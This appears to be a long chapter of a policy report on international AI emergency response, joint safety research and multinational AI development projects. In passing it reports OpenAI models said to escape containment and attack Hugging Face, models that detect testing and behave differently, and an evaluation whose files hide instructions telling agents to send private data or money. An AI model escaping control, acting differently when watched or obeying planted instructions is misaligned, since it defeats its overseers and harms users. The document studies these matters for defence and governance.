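Chatham House suggests staffing the response teams with experts from the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members already test models together and have agreements with leading developers. The teams would help diagnose and contain an incident and advise governments, much as the WHO assembles doctors from several countries during an outbreak. Chatham House would start with allies that already share intelligence, because it doubts that a new international organisation is feasible in the current political climate.

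Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* calls for a network that includes China from the beginning. Members would have to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI system caused harm across borders. Separate agreements would require each government to respond as far as its own laws allowed, and would set a minimum response that every member could meet.

Just Security gives the example of the sexualised images that people made with Grok. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, French police raided the offices of X, the social network where people were using it, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. xAI then blocked such images only in places where they were illegal. Just Security calls this a failure of infrastructure, not of political will. The case supports that only in part. Governments already knew what Grok was doing,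 because users were posting the images publicly, so they would have learned little from exchanging data within 48 hours. They lacked a shared rule or the authority to make xAI stop everywhere. The proposed duty to respond would address that, but because it is regulation, it is harder to agree on than a team of experts.

Who should join the team depends on its purpose. Allies can diagnose an incident more easily because they can share sensitive evidence with each other. But they could not contain an AI agent running on Chinese computers, and RAND's participants wanted Chinese cooperation in that situation. The Chinese government has its own reasons to prepare. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) says that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Governments could start with an allied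 team that shares evidence freely and give it a contact in China for requests that reveal less.

The institutes are not yet equipped for this work. Chatham House says they would need a formal role in crises, secure funding and staff close to political leaders. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found similar gaps in the United States. It describes the government's AI Action Plan as a high-level blueprint that leaves open who would have the authority to act.

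### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Chatham House argues more broadly that governments should prepare now for agreements they are not yet willing to sign. It thinks competition between the United States and China makes binding rules nearly impossible at present, but that a serious AI crisis could briefly change this. Officials who began drafting only then would miss the opportunity, so they should write "off-the-shelf" agreements in advance. These would fix the main duties and leave other parts, such as the sectors covered, for governments to choose once they know what has happened.

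Its precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which states agreed to phase down a group of chemicals used in refrigeration. An American-led draft had existed for years before enough governments were ready to accept it. This shows that an old draft can speed up an agreement, but it is weaker evidence about emergencies, because no sudden disaster produced the amendment and negotiators had time to talk.

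The paper also compares three crises in other fields. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries lent to banks, guaranteed them and bailed them out. Chatham House credits four conditions for this response: all the major economies were suffering at once, experts understood how the trouble was spreading, the necessary institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act quickly. It adds that poorer countries had little say in the rules that followed, although the crisis had hurt them too.

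WannaCry, a malicious program that locked files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It hit over a third of the trusts that run Britain's National Health Service. Some trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. On the evening of the attack, an independent researcher stopped the program from spreading by buying a domain name. Britain centralised its response to cyber emergencies as a result, but the attack led to few new international arrangements, because no institution was responsible for creating them or had a plan ready.

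COVID-19 is the paper's example of failed cooperation. The disease threatened every country, yet governments argued about its origin, competed for vaccines and mostly acted alone. Chatham House concludes that a crisis is least likely to lead to cooperation when its cause is disputed and governments can blame one another.

An AI emergency could easily resemble COVID-19 in this respect. If an American company's agents damaged Chinese infrastructure, the harm would be one-sided, the cause disputed and the culprit foreign. Three cases are also too few to show which of the conditions matter, especially as the authors chose them to illustrate different kinds of response. Drafting early still makes sense without a theory of crises, because a draft takes little work and governments would learn where they disagree by negotiating it.

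Most of the paper concerns rules that might follow a crisis, but its shorter-term advice is more useful for the response itself. Existing organisations can prepare procedures within their present mandates, without waiting for a treaty. For instance, the Financial Stability Board already has arrangements for coordinating in a crisis and could extend them to financial shocks caused by AI.

### The objection that international bodies are too slow

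WannaCry spread around the world in a day, and AI agents may act faster. By the time an international body met, it might be too late to contain the incident. Chatham House concedes that long talks among many states would probably be too slow for an AI emergency. It would use such talks beforehand to agree on terms and limits, and rely on direct contacts once an emergency begins.

This reply works better for some stages than for others. A developer can stop its own system in minutes and should be able to do so without a committee's approval. Diagnosis took longer than containment in the Hugging Face case because two companies each lacked information that the other had. Recovery and review take weeks or months. The objection is therefore a good reason not to put an international body in charge of the first hours, but it is only a weak reason to keep that body out of the later work.

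Governments could make an international body faster by letting its staff act without a vote, for example by sending a team as soon as a state asks for one. If its members had to agree each time, the body would be as slow as critics expect.

### Copies that nobody can recall

If someone has copied a model's weights, the developer can no longer stop every copy by switching the model off. Suppose there are 20 copies around the world, and responders have a 95 percent chance of finding and deleting each one, independently of the others. Their chance of deleting all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Even with a 99 percent chance for each copy, it is only about 82 percent. When anyone can download the weights, nobody knows how many copies there are.

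Responders could still limit the harm from stolen weights without recovering them. A large model needs powerful computers, so cloud providers can look for it and refuse to run it. Software companies can repair the flaws it exploits, and hospitals can disconnect the systems it is attacking. These measures work less well against a small model, which runs on ordinary machines. Somani and colleagues recommend stronger protection for weights as one of their containment measures, which is sensible because preventing theft is more reliable than trying to contain a stolen copy.

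The same property can help defenders. Hugging Face could investigate the attack because nobody could take away the open model it used. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, concluded that defenders everywhere need such models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that where attackers have a strong advantage, open models may well help them more than they help defenders. According to Help Net Security, he wanted rigorous testing before release to settle this for each model. Both positions are consistent with the Hugging Face case, in which the attacker was a closed model with its safeguards off.

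### Whether help encourages carelessness

Economists use the term "moral hazard" for the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the cost. Suppose an AI accident would cost a country 1,000, and a safety measure costing 15 lowers its probability from 5 to 3 percent. The measure reduces the expected harm by 20, so the country adopts it. Now suppose an international team would halve the harm from an accident, and other states would pay the 450 it costs. The measure then saves the country only 10, so it no longer seems worth 15.

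The expected cost to everyone is then:

| Arrangement | Does the country adopt the measure? | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No international team | Yes | 15 + 0.03 × 1,000 = 45 |
| Free help | No | 0.05 × (500 + 450) = 47.5 |
| Help that the country repays | Yes | 15 + 0.03 × (500 + 450) = 43.5 |

In this example, the world is worse off with free help than with no help, and best off with help that must be paid for. The remedy is therefore to charge whoever could have prevented the accident. For AI, that will often be a foreign developer rather than the country asking for help, so a rule that the recipient pays would often charge the wrong party. Poor countries might also delay asking for help if they feared the bill.

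Free help would be worthwhile if the numbers were different, and for AI the objection to it rests more on economic reasoning than on evidence. In June 2026, OpenAI let the test continue even though it had no international rescue team to rely on.

### Emergency powers

Fast containment may require a government to seize data, disconnect networks or order a company to turn off its systems. A government could use the same powers against critics or competitors, or keep them after the danger has passed. In two of RAND's four exercises, participants raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed building shutdown switches into networked products. A hacker who gained control of the switch for a city's delivery robots, for example, could turn them all off.

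After the Hugging Face attack, members of the US Congress introduced a "kill-switch" bill. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*, it would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their autonomous systems. Requiring developers to keep a working switch is less open to abuse than giving the government its own switch, but someone must still decide when a developer has to use it.

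Chatham House proposes letting governments demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, but only when an incident meets conditions written in advance. Courts and the public would be able to examine what governments did. Time limits would also help, although governments can extend them. Even successful emergency action can shift power for longer than anyone planned. For example, critics of the response to the financial crisis complained that it entrenched unelected regulators as guardians of the financial system.

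An international body modelled on the Assistance Convention would have few powers to abuse, since it could act in a country only at that country's request. For the same reason, it could do nothing about a dangerous system in a country whose government refused to ask for help.

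## Joint research on AI safety

Responders to an AI emergency rely on methods researchers developed beforehand, such as ways to detect covert behavior by a model. Several states can develop such methods through joint research, which they fund, staff or direct together. Joint projects differ in which resources their members pool.

| What members pool | What it allows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
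| Money | Work that no member would pay for alone | Each member would rather the others paid |
| People | Teams with skills or languages that one country lacks | Companies want the same specialists |
| Computing power | Experiments on large models | The same computers can train dangerous systems |
| Access to models | Study of the newest systems | Developers fear theft and imitation |
| Results | Members can build on one another's findings | Some findings help rivals |

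*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes collaboration, in which partners work together, from coordination, in which they agree on goals and pursue them separately. Only collaboration counts as joint research. The American and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they tested a model together. The statement on AI safety that ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed in Seoul in 2024 was an example of coordination.

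Scientific assessment, by contrast, summarises what is already known. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, does this for AI, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does it for the climate. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that one of the climate panel's assessments drew on 14,000 papers, and warned that a similar panel for AI would have little research on advanced systems to summarise.

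### Why states may spend too little

The argument for joint safety research has three premises:

1. Safety knowledge benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it, so each state and company spends less on it than would be best for all of them together.
2. States that pool their resources can correct this.
3. They can share the results without helping a rival build stronger AI systems.

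The first premise is about how much research gets done. Suppose there are five possible projects, each costing 10. The first is worth 12 to each of ten states, the second 8, the third 5, the fourth 2 and the fifth 0.5. A state acting alone would pay only for the first. But the ten states together would gain 80 from the second project, 50 from the third and 20 from the fourth, so these are worth their cost too. If the states split the cost of the first four projects equally, each pays 4 and gets benefits worth 27.

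Companies have more reason to fund safety research when it helps them sell their products. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) reports that doubts about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to the adoption of AI agents. A developer that makes its agents more reliable can therefore expect to earn some of the money back. It earns much less from research on how to check another country's claims about its AI, or on how to stop people removing the safeguards from models that anyone can download, so joint funding would make the most difference in those areas.

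The second premise holds only if governments add to what they already spend. A state that cuts its national programme by the amount it pays into a common fund has not increased the total. More research may also be the wrong remedy for some harms. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, developers needed a reason to use the methods.

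### Whether shared safety research helps rivals

The third premise is the most doubtful. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A Soviet weapon with this device was less dangerous to Americans and no more powerful. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it also helped that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

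AI safety methods are often hard to separate from the technology they protect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. This can make the model less likely to help a criminal, but it also makes the model better at ordinary tasks. A government that shared such a method with a rival would help the rival make its models more useful as well as safer. Even a method that improved only safety could let the rival deploy a system it had been holding back over safety concerns.

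Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in doing safety research with a rival. The work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, or it may help the rival more than the state. It may expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure. The rival may also misuse the access it gains, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of research and judge that verification and shared protocols are easier for rivals to work on together than infrastructure and evaluation.

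Verification comes closest to satisfying the premise. It means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. A method for confirming that number does not help anyone train a better model. The partners can also limit what the check reveals. For example, the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

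Even so, verification research carries some risk. Designing a check that works inside a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and inspectors in a data centre may learn how its owner secures it. A partner could also build in a secret way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make this harder to hide.

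Research on evaluating dangerous capabilities can improve AI models and reveal sensitive information. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, evaluators try to get the best possible performance out of it, and their techniques can also improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers later built this instruction into some of their products. A government that wants a dangerous capability can also use a good test to measure how close it is to having one. Writing the test may require experts to disclose what they know about weapons or their own country's defences.

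Other evaluations are less sensitive. Partners can test whether a model makes false statements, or study why a test gives unreliable results, without revealing much. Bucknall and colleagues therefore do not advise rivals to avoid all joint work on evaluations.

Their comparison rests on expert judgement rather than measurement, and it covers the risks of cooperation but not the size of the benefits. A research area could be safe to share partly because its results matter less. Verification research, for instance, is most useful when states have a limit to verify, and the United States and China have not agreed on one for frontier AI. The research could still come before such an agreement. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to measure nuclear explosions, which helped their governments make progress on arms control.

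Individual American and Chinese scientists already work together on AI safety. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and Bucknall and colleagues found that it had kept that position. This is good evidence that rivals can do publishable research together, but it doesn't show whether they could share work that neither government would want published.

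### The AI Safety Project

Ho and colleagues propose a much larger effort, the AI Safety Project, modeled on large scientific collaborations such as CERN. It would bring leading researchers and engineers together to make advanced systems more reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues do not say how many people or how much computing power it would need.

Ho and colleagues expected the project's first members to be the American and British governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups, because views of AI risk differ around the world and these were the most concerned about it. Membership would widen later, so that developers in other countries would recognise the results and use them.

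The project would get access to advanced models through agreements with their developers. Staff would need different levels of access. Researchers can design many tests by sending a model questions and reading its answers, as an ordinary customer does. Those who study how a model works internally need its weights, but may be able to use an older model whose theft would do less damage. The project would also restrict what information each team could see, and review research internally before releasing it.

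The project would publish findings that matter for safety. Members could jointly own other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, giving states a reason to join. This implies that Ho and colleagues expect some of the research to be useful beyond safety, so the problem of helping rivals would also arise within the project.

The project needs many members for its methods to spread, but restricting membership is one way to protect secrets. It could publish its tests and general methods for everyone while a smaller group worked with sensitive models. States outside that group would then have to trust results they could not fully check.

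### The institutes' network and its tests

Governments have so far built a smaller body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024. In its founding *Mission statement*, the network promised to advance research with the scientific community and to share the most relevant results "as appropriate". In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

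*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so the network offers little evidence on whether rivals can share safety research.

The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024, using software that the British and Singaporeans had already built. In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, which examined whether models' safeguards hold up in different languages. Rahmat Lim's *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives*, a note by a law firm, says this test covered ten languages, from Cantonese to Telugu, and five kinds of harm,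 including violent crime and breaches of privacy. The exercise also included cybersecurity testing.

The third test, in July 2025, examined AI agents. All members except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task in its part on fraud and leaks. Some were direct requests to do something harmful, such as retrieving another person's chat history. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The rest required care; for example, a user might ask the agent to post several messages, one of which contained a password. The agents used simulated tools, so no real money or data was at risk.

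Singapore ran the tests. The other institutes translated the tasks and checked the answers in their own languages, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. Two models served as agents, and two others judged the results alongside human reviewers.

According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the agents passed only about 40 percent of the tasks in English and did slightly worse on average in the other eight languages. The best pass rate in any language was about 57 percent for the larger model and 35 percent for the smaller one. An earlier exercise tested conversations instead of agents, and its best pass rates were about 99 percent. The two exercises used different models and topics, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much harder it is to make agents safe.

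Under the rules set out by Seah and colleagues, an agent could fail without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless task or, in some cases, by being unable to operate the tools. The sample was also small. The organisers counted about 1,500 tasks, but these appear to be 158 English tasks repeated in nine languages. If so, a pass rate near 40 percent for one model in one language would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so a slight advantage for English could be due to chance.

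The AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers in 23 to 28 percent of cases and were more lenient than the reviewers in most languages. Institutes therefore still need people who can read an agent's work in languages such as Kiswahili and Korean. Few governments employ speakers of all nine languages, which gives them a practical reason to test together.

In the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU teams gave two open models a set of public hacking exercises and varied the test conditions. Raising the amount of text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) produced almost no additional successes. The teams also found faults in the test environment in 13 to 40 percent of the failed tasks, so they may have underestimated the agents. Without checks like these, two governments could disagree about the same model's abilities only because they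 had set up their tests differently.

The organisers mainly wanted to improve their methods, and they used only material that was safe to share. They worked with public datasets and withheld the names of the models, so they did not have to decide whether to show one another a new way of getting a model to help with a weapon. Canada's institute has since argued for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their methods but withhold dangerous test questions and techniques for defeating safeguards.

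*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no published joint exercise by the network after July 2025, but the members have continued to work on shared methods. They met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It explains how to choose a test, run it and make the results comparable. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also reports that it and South Korea's institute jointly tested whether agents can do routine office work without leaking data.

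Besides people and results, countries also pool money for joint research. One example is the Alignment Project, a research fund that Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million. The British institute runs the fund, and Canada's AI safety institute joined as a partner, along with several companies and foundations.

### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists have made more progress agreeing on what to study. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss a draft by eight scientists from North America, China and Singapore. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), sorted technical safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release.

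A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, produced the updated version by Casper and colleagues. They added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse and accidents had shown that prevention was not enough. This area includes fixing software flaws faster and sharing reports of incidents. The contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and several Chinese universities.

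Both versions identify "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors can share with little harm to themselves. The usual comparison is with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange safety information because a crash hurts both. The comparison is weaker for states that fear each other's military use of AI, since neither company expects the other to use shared safety data against it in a war.

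The Singapore Consensus is what Bucknall and colleagues call coordination. It does not commit anyone to provide money, staff or access. The 2025 contributors also took part as individuals, so their agreement that a topic deserved study did not oblige their employers to share anything.

### Researchers, models and goals

Ho and colleagues worry about drawing safety researchers away from companies, because the researchers may do better work close to the systems they are trying to make safe. Companies also need safety researchers on hand for daily decisions, such as whether to stop a test.

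Whether the project would do more good than harm depends on whom it hired. Suppose it employs 100 researchers, and each does 60 percent as much useful safety work as they would inside a company. Together they would do as much as 60 company researchers. If 40 of them came from companies and the rest were new to the field, total safety work would rise. If 70 came from companies, it would fall. Ho and colleagues suggest letting company researchers hold joint posts, and hope that the project's prestige would attract people who would otherwise work on something else. A project that recruited mainly from university departments in mathematics or security would be easier to defend than one that hired from AI companies.

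Companies may also refuse to open their models, although OpenAI let the American and British institutes test its o1 model together before releasing it in 2024. Access for two close allies is much easier to arrange than access for a large international staff. Even Singapore, which helped lead the network's tests, was still looking for access to frontier models a year and a half after the network began. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the country signed an agreement with Microsoft in June 2026 to look for ways to gain that access.

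A joint project could do some of its work without any company's permission. Casper and colleagues estimate that models with published weights are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so researchers can download a fairly advanced system and study its internals. But their findings may not apply to the newest models. Some recent systems can detect when someone is testing them and may behave differently, and researchers need access to those systems to understand this behavior. Companies might agree to provide access voluntarily, but they could withdraw from the agreement if the results were embarrassing.

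The remaining objection is that safety research, unlike the Manhattan Project, has no single goal to organise around. The 2026 version of the Singapore Consensus supports that factual premise. It covers topics ranging from screening orders for synthetic DNA to keeping an AI system's written reasoning honest, and no single experiment would settle them all.

However, a joint programme can give each project its own goal. The institutes did this in their third test, when one team studied fraud and leaks while another studied cybersecurity. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) advised the network to choose topics that are urgent, suit the institutes' skills and benefit from joint work. Members could follow this advice without agreeing on what matters most in AI safety.

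The lack of a common goal would be harder to manage in a single laboratory. Because its computing power would be fixed, a large experiment on one problem would delay work on the others. Member states would have to agree on priorities or let a director set them, and a state that disliked the choice might stop funding the laboratory.

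## Joint development of advanced AI

Joint safety research can use models that companies have already built. Other proposals would have states build advanced AI themselves, paying for the computers, training the models and deciding who may use them. These proposals range from sharing a supercomputer to giving one international laboratory a worldwide monopoly.

European countries already share supercomputers through EuroHPC, a body they fund together with the EU. In *Building CERN for AI*, written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) go further and design a multinational laboratory. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a consortium led by the United States to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought defines AGI as AI that can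 do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single project, with all rival projects forbidden.

| | Shared computing (EuroHPC) | Laboratory (CERN for AI) | Consortium led by one state (Intelsat for AGI) | Exclusive project (MAGIC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The EU, its member states and some other countries | EU and neighbouring states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | The US and eight allies, with others free to buy in | Any state that signs the treaty |
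| Funding | Mostly EU and national budgets | €30–35 billion over three years, mostly up front | Members and companies buy shares | No budget given |
| Model weights | Users keep what they train | The laboratory publishes, licenses or withholds them, depending on the risk | Each founder holds an encrypted part | They stay in a secure facility |
| Voting | Partly by contribution | Partly by contribution | 52 percent for the US, two thirds needed for major decisions | No rule given |
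| Outsiders | Free to build their own systems | Can join less sensitive work | Lose AI trade unless they stop frontier training | Cannot buy advanced chips |

### A shared computing facility

EuroHPC's members pool money for supercomputers and let researchers and companies decide what to run on them. According to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), all its working supercomputers are among the world's 500 most powerful, and one is in the top ten. Whoever trains a model on a shared supercomputer normally keeps the weights, so the members do not have to agree on who controls the model.

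The EU wants to add "gigafactories", data centres large enough for advanced AI. It opened a call for seven of them on 30 July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). EuroHPC and 18 member states would jointly buy computing time at the winning sites, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). The European Commission expected up to €10 billion from EU and national budgets and at least €20 billion from private investors. It had originally wanted to invest €20 billion of public money, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*.

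By 22 October nobody had submitted a bid. The deadline for the larger sites moved from 12 November to 3 December and then, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, to 30 December. Bids for medium-sized sites are due on 4 February 2027, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in November that member states had asked for more time to arrange financing and contracts. She still hoped work could start within a year.

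An earlier round drew 77 gigafactory proposals for 60 locations, when the Commission had expected four or five. Many countries want to host a gigafactory, but agreeing on who pays takes longer. The chips would come largely from abroad. Infobae reports that the Commission signed letters of intent with the American suppliers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

### CERN for AI

The laboratory designed by Petropoulos and colleagues would hire its own researchers and train its own general-purpose models, aiming to make them trustworthy. Full members would pay the most and would have voting rights and access to sensitive research. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive work. Universities and companies from other countries could join particular programmes under security rules. A member that passed on technology without permission could lose its vote, access or membership.

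About €25 billion of the initial €30–35 billion would go to data centres. The EU, national governments and private partners would commit most of the money in advance, and the laboratory could later earn more by licensing models and renting out spare computing power. Members would have to keep paying after the first three years, because AI chips last only about four years on average.

Each member state would send one political representative to the board. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, and a representative of the European Commission could break ties. The board would appoint the director and approve major releases, but would stay out of daily work, since governments might otherwise steer money towards their own industries.

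Petropoulos and colleagues propose three ways to release a model. The laboratory would start by publishing the model's weights, so that small companies could build on them. If a model was too dangerous to publish, the laboratory would license the weights to approved firms. If even that was too risky, it would keep the weights and sell access to the running model. As models became more dangerous, the laboratory would look more like a commercial AI company, and its members would have to agree on how to divide the income.

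Europe now has a much smaller version. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) announced the European Future AI Initiative on 2 December. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland are setting up a non-profit research laboratory with the Commission's support. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, and the seven states plan to provide 100 million hours of processor time a year, enough to run about 11,400 AI processors continuously.

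According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, a consortium of states will own the EFAI laboratory, and other states can join. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and allocate the computing time. It plans to work on subjects such as models of the physical world and simulation, as well as chatbots. Some of the private contribution will be computing time and engineering help instead of cash. The founders promise open science but have not yet decided how to license the models or their weights.

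Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* says the laboratory should start operating in the second quarter of 2027. It seems to have grown out of a plan by France, Germany and the Commission, which Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* said was expected to launch in the first quarter of 2026. If so, it launched at least eight months late.

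The Commission also runs the RAISE programme, which gives scientists access to AI tools. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reports that companies and foundations have pledged models, computing power and data to RAISE. Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what is needed, and calls for a single pan-European research centre. EFAI will at least have its own staff, but its starting resources of just over €1 billion are about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues asked for.

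### How CERN and ITER work

CERN's 25 member states contribute according to national income to an annual budget of roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs, but each has one vote on its council. The founding convention excludes military work and requires CERN to make its results public. Members have therefore never had to decide who could use a dangerous discovery, which would be the hardest decision for an AI laboratory.

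CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, was delayed despite stable funding. CERN's council approved it in 1994. A 2001 review found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million francs more than its budget of 2.6 billion. The collider started in 2008, three years later than planned, and broke down after nine days. Repairs took more than a year. CERN began studying a successor in 2014, and the council expects to decide around 2028 whether to build it. By December 2025, private donors had pledged €860 million towards the successor, according to CERN (2025).

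ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has had more trouble. Its members are the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU pays about 45 percent of the construction cost and the others about 9 percent each. Members supply most of their share as components made by their own industries, and all have the right to use the resulting technology.

This arrangement helped win political support, but it also meant that factories on three continents had to build parts of one very precise machine. When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and switch the reactor on in 2016. The cost has since passed €20 billion, and under the schedule proposed in 2024, research will begin in 2034. Supporters of France and Japan argued for about 18 months over the choice of site alone.

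ITER shows that the United States, China and Russia can build something together. It kept Russia as a member after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, whereas CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024. But commercial fusion power is still far off, so ITER's members have not had to fear that another member would soon use the results against them. Members of a joint AI project would have to fear this, and an 18-year delay like ITER's would make the project pointless.

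### A consortium led by one state

Forethought prefers Intelsat to CERN as a precedent. Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that satellites, like AI, had commercial and strategic value, while CERN's discoveries mostly have neither.

The United States had the technology to build a network alone, but it wanted a political victory over the Soviet Union and a system that also served developing countries. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European states, Canada, Japan and Australia. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 percent. Important decisions also required 12.5 percent from other members, so the Americans needed some European support. After 60 days without agreement, this requirement fell to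 8.5 percent for decisions on matters such as budgets and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5 percent between them, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

Intelsat's network reached every inhabited continent by 1969. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of the vote at 40 percent. Intelsat also avoided ITER's main difficulty by giving members' companies contracts in proportion to investment only if their price and quality were competitive.

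Forethought's 2026 proposal applies this model to AGI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The consortium would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt.

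The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders would together hold 15 percent. Countries in good standing would receive 10 percent, and governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

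The voting rule has a possible loophole, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought all 23 percent and only countries' votes counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. That would give it a two-thirds majority by itself, restrained only by the founders' rule. A treaty could prevent this by fixing the American vote at 52 percent.

Forethought also proposes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and each founder's leaders could switch the centres off. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Encryption protects a stored model better than a running one, because computers need the weights in usable form to run the model.

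Members would ban frontier training outside the project, so the joint project would be exclusive as well as American-led. Other countries that stopped such training would receive shares and cheap but restricted access to the models. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade. Forethought calls the proposal tentative and expects many details to be wrong.

### The MAGIC consortium

MAGIC's members would begin with a much broader ban, forbidding anyone but MAGIC to train a model using more than a set amount of computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Members would require cloud companies to block larger training runs and would withhold advanced chips from states that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow AI systems for tasks such as medical imaging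 and fraud detection would remain legal.

Inside the facility, researchers would first try to make safe versions of models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They would build more capable models only after proving these first models safe, and would otherwise stop and wait for new ideas. *Taking control* (2023) presents the same plan and argues that a global limit on computing power would let MAGIC do this work without being drawn into a race.

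The facility could be in a neutral country such as Singapore. It would have no internet connection, and its scientists would face prison for revealing secrets. Any state could join the ban and share in the scientific results, but only selected experts would see the most sensitive research.

Hausenloy and colleagues do not propose a budget or a voting rule, and they set aside the question of whether states would agree to the ban. The missing voting rule is the more serious gap, because a project with a monopoly on the most powerful AI would have to decide when a model was safe enough to use and who could use it first. The proposal does not explain how members would settle disagreements over these decisions.

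### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Governments have discussed a monopoly of this kind before. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines, and license the safer uses. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator.

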